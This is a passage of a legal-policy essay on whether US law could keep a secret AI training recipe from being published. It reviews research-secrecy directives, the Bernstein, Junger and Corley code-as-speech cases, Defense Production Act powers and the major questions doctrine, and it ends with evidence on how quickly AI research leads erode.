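The directive covers fundamental research, which it defines much as the export rules do, and excludes proprietary research and industrial development. Under the directive, if national security requires the government to control the results of federally funded fundamental research, the government must classify them. Agencies may not restrict unclassified fundamental research or its publication except as a statute provides. They should decide whether to classify a project before they award the grant or contract, and review the project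 periodically.

Suppose the university group had an unclassified Department of Energy grant. If the department had seen no need for secrecy at the start, it could not now forbid publication by sending the group a letter calling the recipe "sensitive". It would have to classify the work, and to do that it would have to satisfy Executive Order 13526's ownership condition and its rule on basic research.

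The directive has two large weaknesses. It doesn't protect work that a company pays for, and it is only presidential policy, which any president can replace. But later administrations have reaffirmed it, and universities rely on it when they negotiate contracts.

The Constitution may also limit grant conditions. In 1991 a federal judge ruled for Stanford University, which had refused a contract clause that would have let officials block publication of preliminary findings from research on an artificial heart device. The judge thought the government could not buy control over the researchers' speech in this way. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the government would have a much stronger case if a contract involved real secrets.

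### When code counts as speech

A researcher can publish a training method as an explanation, as code or as both. Three lawsuits from around 2000 show how judges treat code.

#### Bernstein

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in source code, and later in English instructions. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" any of the three, so he sued. Control over such software moved to the Commerce Department in 1996. Under its new rules, anyone could export a printed book of encryption code, but exporting the same code on a floppy disk required a licence.

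The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein, two to one, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint. It also lacked the safeguards that might have made it constitutional. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, they faced no deadline once they had referred an application to the President, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

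The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher replied that a person must first translate source code into a form the computer can run, and that expression doesn't lose its protection just because it is also useful. She kept the ruling narrow, writing that much software is surely not expressive. But she added that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas, as opposed to products, seemed to "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment".

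That remark would help the university group a great deal if the ruling still stood, but in September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel of judges. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but the case ended in 2003 without another appeals court ruling on whether code is speech.

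The government had avoided a final ruling in *The Progressive*'s case in a similar way. In a 2015 case reproduced by Open Casebook, two inventors claimed that the Invention Secrecy Act violated the First Amendment. The judge dismissed the claim without deciding whether the Act was constitutional, because the government had already lifted the secrecy orders on their patent application and they no longer faced any restriction on their speech.

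#### Junger

Peter Junger, who taught a course in Ohio on computers and the law, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but told him an electronic version containing the code would need a licence. A trial judge held that such code was too functional to deserve First Amendment protection.

The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. He thought judges should consider what the code does when they decide whether a restriction is justified, not when they decide whether the code is speech. The government would have to show that the harm was "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce the harm directly. Martin accepted that national security can outweigh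 free speech, but found that the evidence did not settle whether it did here. The court sent the case back to the trial judge to consider under the new rules.

Harvard's Belfer Center compared these two cases with a third, brought by Philip Karn, and described the courts as split. Karn's case also went back to a lower court.

*Junger* is still binding on federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. That could matter if the example project were at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and the government sued a nearby university. But several leading AI companies are in California, where the Ninth Circuit's withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein* is not binding.

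#### Corley

In November 1999 Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted an article on its website about DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs, and included the code. A Norwegian teenager and two people he had met online had written the program. Eight film studios sued Corley under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans trafficking in such tools. He said he had included the code because journalists have to show their evidence.

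In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. The court accepted that the First Amendment can protect code, but it treated the ban as "content-neutral", meaning that Congress was restricting what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. The government can justify such a rule much more easily than one that targets ideas. The order stood even though hundreds of other websites had also posted the program.

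*Corley* has lasted better than *Bernstein*. Mark and Scher cite several later rulings that follow it, including one from a federal appeals court in Washington in 2022. *Corley* would be the government's best precedent for blocking ready-to-run training code, because the studios did not have to show anything like the near-certain disaster that Justice Stewart required in the Pentagon Papers case.

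A similar order would do little to protect the recipe, though. Corley remained free to explain in words how DeCSS worked. If the university group could still publish a paper naming the eleven techniques and their order, other engineers could write the code themselves. To keep the recipe secret, the government would have to suppress the explanation too, and it could then hardly claim to be restricting only what the code does. It would also need a statute, because Congress had specifically banned tools like DeCSS but has passed no comparable law on training code.

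### Algorithms, weights and research secrecy

Mark and Scher rely on these cases to argue that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. Engineers write training algorithms in readable languages such as Python, teach them at universities and discuss them with one another. Nobody discusses a model's weights number by number, and Mark and Scher regard the weights as instructions to a machine, like object code.

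The conclusion about algorithms seems right. Even if a judge thought code was mostly functional, a written explanation of a training method would still be ordinary scientific speech.

The conclusion about weights is less secure. Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, but the court ruled only on source code and left object code undecided. Weights also have a reasonable claim to some protection. Researchers publish them so that others can test a claim or study how a model works. Fletcher valued source code partly because other cryptographers could turn it into a working program and check its security. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacy records, the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, even when the information was mostly raw data.

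This disagreement may matter less than it appears. Even if weights are speech, Congress could probably restrict the release of dangerous ones with a law aimed at what they do, as it did with DeCSS. The government would need a law authorizing it to block their release even if they are not speech. A company that trained its own model would own the weights in either case.

Other rulings give code less protection than *Junger* does. Mark and Scher cite a judge's refusal to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions, and decisions upholding limits on files for making untraceable guns. They also suggest that commercial research might receive less protection than academic research, but courts usually reserve the weaker protection for advertising and similar speech. A conference paper by a company's scientists contains the same kind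 of claims as a university paper, so the author's employer should make little difference.

The First Amendment would help the company much less if it only wanted to use the recipe. Training a model is an industrial activity, and Congress could regulate it without restricting what anyone says. The university group's paper would be much harder to ban, but publishing it would end the recipe's secrecy.

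#### Could punishment replace censorship?

Mark and Scher call a scheme for classifying private research a classic prior restraint, though they point out that labeling research as classified is not enough to create one. In the Pentagon Papers case, the government had classified the documents years earlier, but the restraint began only when it asked a judge to stop publication.

Congress might try to avoid this problem with a law that punished researchers only after they published. Such a law would still restrict speech because of its content, so the government would have to show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test, called strict scrutiny, is also demanding, but it doesn't require the government to prove that disaster is imminent.

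The best precedent for such a law is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach two foreign organisations, both designated as terrorist by the government, how to use international law and resolve conflicts peacefully. A statute made it a crime to give such organisations training or expert advice. The Supreme Court upheld the statute as applied to this teaching, by six votes to three. It accepted the government's judgement that even peaceful help could free resources for violence or make the organisations look legitimate. The government did not have to show that either organisation was planning an attack.

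Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could support restrictions on releasing open models, because a dangerous model would also save terrorists effort and money. *Holder* helps with their main difficulty, that many of the feared harms haven't happened yet. A judge who followed it might defer to officials who predicted that a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

But the statute in *Holder* covered only help given to a foreign terrorist organisation or in coordination with one. The Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently about the organisations, and it did not suggest that Congress could extend the ban to help for domestic groups. A university that publishes a training method for everyone is speaking independently. *Holder* would therefore be a weak precedent for stopping publication, though a good one for prosecuting a researcher who taught the method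 to a terrorist organisation's engineers.

### Looking for a statute

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, surveyed the laws that might let the government track and license frontier AI. They deliberately included some unlikely ones. Their short answer was still that existing law could not support a comprehensive system. Some of the powers they list could nevertheless be useful against a rediscovered recipe:

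| Power | What it allows | Possible use against the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Giving defence contracts priority and allocating resources | Steering computing power towards approved customers |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | Subsidies and other incentives | Paying the company to work on national defence |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Demanding information from industry and approving agreements between companies | Finding out who has the recipe and encouraging companies to keep it private |
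| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Seizing or closing electronic devices in a national emergency | Shutting down servers |
| Funding conditions | Attaching rules to federal contracts and perhaps grants | Restricting researchers who want federal money |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War, mainly to secure supplies for the armed forces. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the Act to make developers report their training, security measures and safety tests. The likely basis was section 705, which lets the government collect information by regulation, subpoena or other means.

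Critics of the reporting rule objected that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found that objection legally dubious. Mark and Scher make a similar argument against using the Act to classify research or stop publication, where it seems much stronger, because a reporting rule lets the government learn about a company's methods without forbidding the company to discuss them. The Act also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, but that power seems a poor fit for a training method, which doesn't run out when more people use it.

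The Act might be more useful for helping companies that want to cooperate. Title VII lets the government approve voluntary agreements that might otherwise violate antitrust law. Several AI companies could agree not to publish a dangerous method, much as physicists agreed to withhold fission research in 1940. The government could also offer the company that found the method a contract to develop it further, which would give officials a basis for classifying the new work. A company could refuse either arrangement. The Act also needs periodic renewal, and the version Bullock and colleagues analysed was due to expire in September 2025.

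Emergency powers are a poor substitute. Bullock and colleagues think the government is unlikely to use section 606(c) for AI. Shutting down a university's servers would not make anyone forget the recipe and would cause enormous disruption. The sanctions law, IEEPA, applies only where there is a foreign interest, and it exempts informational materials. The President could not easily rely on constitutional power alone either. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, although he argued that the army needed the steel.

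#### The major questions doctrine

Officials might argue that a broadly worded statute covers AI research. The major questions doctrine is a rule against this kind of argument. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" to justify a plan to cut emissions by shifting electricity production from coal to cleaner sources. The Supreme Court held that a decision with such large economic and political consequences required clear authorisation from Congress, which those words did not provide.

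Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has the authority to classify private AI research, and classifying it would be at least as large a step as the emissions plan. Since 2024, judges have also had to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading.

A Supreme Court ruling of February 2026 gives their conclusion limited further support. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not allow the President to impose tariffs. The administration had relied on a power to "regulate" imports during an emergency. The majority would not read that word as including a power to tax, even though the statute concerns foreign threats and gives the President wide discretion.

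However, only Chief Justice Roberts and two others in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough, and the dissenters argued that the doctrine should not apply to a foreign affairs statute of this kind. The Court therefore did not settle how the doctrine works in national security cases. Tariffs also involve Congress's power to tax, which has especially strong constitutional protection. A secrecy rule would not raise that issue, but its effect on speech would give judges a different reason to require clear wording from Congress.

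These doubts matter most for a broad rule. A narrow order against one company might not raise a major question if a statute clearly covered the company's conduct. But no statute clearly covers a private American who explains a general training method to other Americans.

### Andreessen's account

Some officials may have thought the government had more power than this. In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, the investor Marc Andreessen said that Biden administration officials had discouraged him from funding AI start-ups in meetings earlier that year, telling him that a few large companies would dominate the field under close government control. He objected that universities everywhere taught the mathematics behind AI. He recalled the officials replying that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to that mathematics.

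Andreessen did not name the officials, and his account rests on his memory of private conversations. He also had a political interest in the story, since he had backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election. His account differs from the Biden administration's published policy. In July 2024, the Commerce Department recommended monitoring the risks of open-weight models but found too little evidence to justify restricting them.

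Even if he remembered the remark accurately, it was a poor guide to the law. The Atomic Energy Act restricts certain nuclear information, but Congress passed it specifically for that purpose, and much of nuclear physics remained open. An official who wanted to classify the mathematics of AI would have no similar statute, and the ideas are already in textbooks. The threat might still have deterred investors, who could have avoided AI start-ups before any court ruled on whether the government had that power.

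### How long a lead lasts

If the law can't stop independent researchers, the project's secrecy will last only until one of them finds and publishes the recipe. Recent AI results suggest this could happen quickly.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. OpenAI released its work on 26 October, according to *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (New York Times, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof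 and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

If Anthropic had kept its discovery secret, it would have been the only company to know it for at most ten days. Two companies with similarly capable models reached the same difficult result at almost the same time. As more research becomes automated, a rival may need only a comparable model and enough computing power to repeat a discovery.

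Unlike a training recipe, the hypothesis was a famous open question, so both companies knew what to look for, and they could easily check a proof. Nobody outside the example project would know that a particular combination of eleven techniques was worth trying. Testing it properly might require an expensive training run, and a company might try many other combinations first. One case of two laboratories solving the same problem in the same month also doesn't establish how often this happens, because nobody hears about the discoveries that only one laboratory has made and kept secret.

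The gap between open-weight and closed models is a broader but less direct measure. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months, but it used a different method, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the best of them.

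These estimates suggest that competitors soon reach a given level of performance even when weights and methods are kept secret. But the estimates compare released models, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones, so the real lead may be longer. A government project that never released its model could be even further ahead, or further behind, without outsiders knowing.

A competitor might also match the model's performance without discovering its recipe, by using distillation, more computing power or a method of its own. The example project could therefore lose its lead while its recipe stayed secret, and the government would then have much less reason to protect the recipe.
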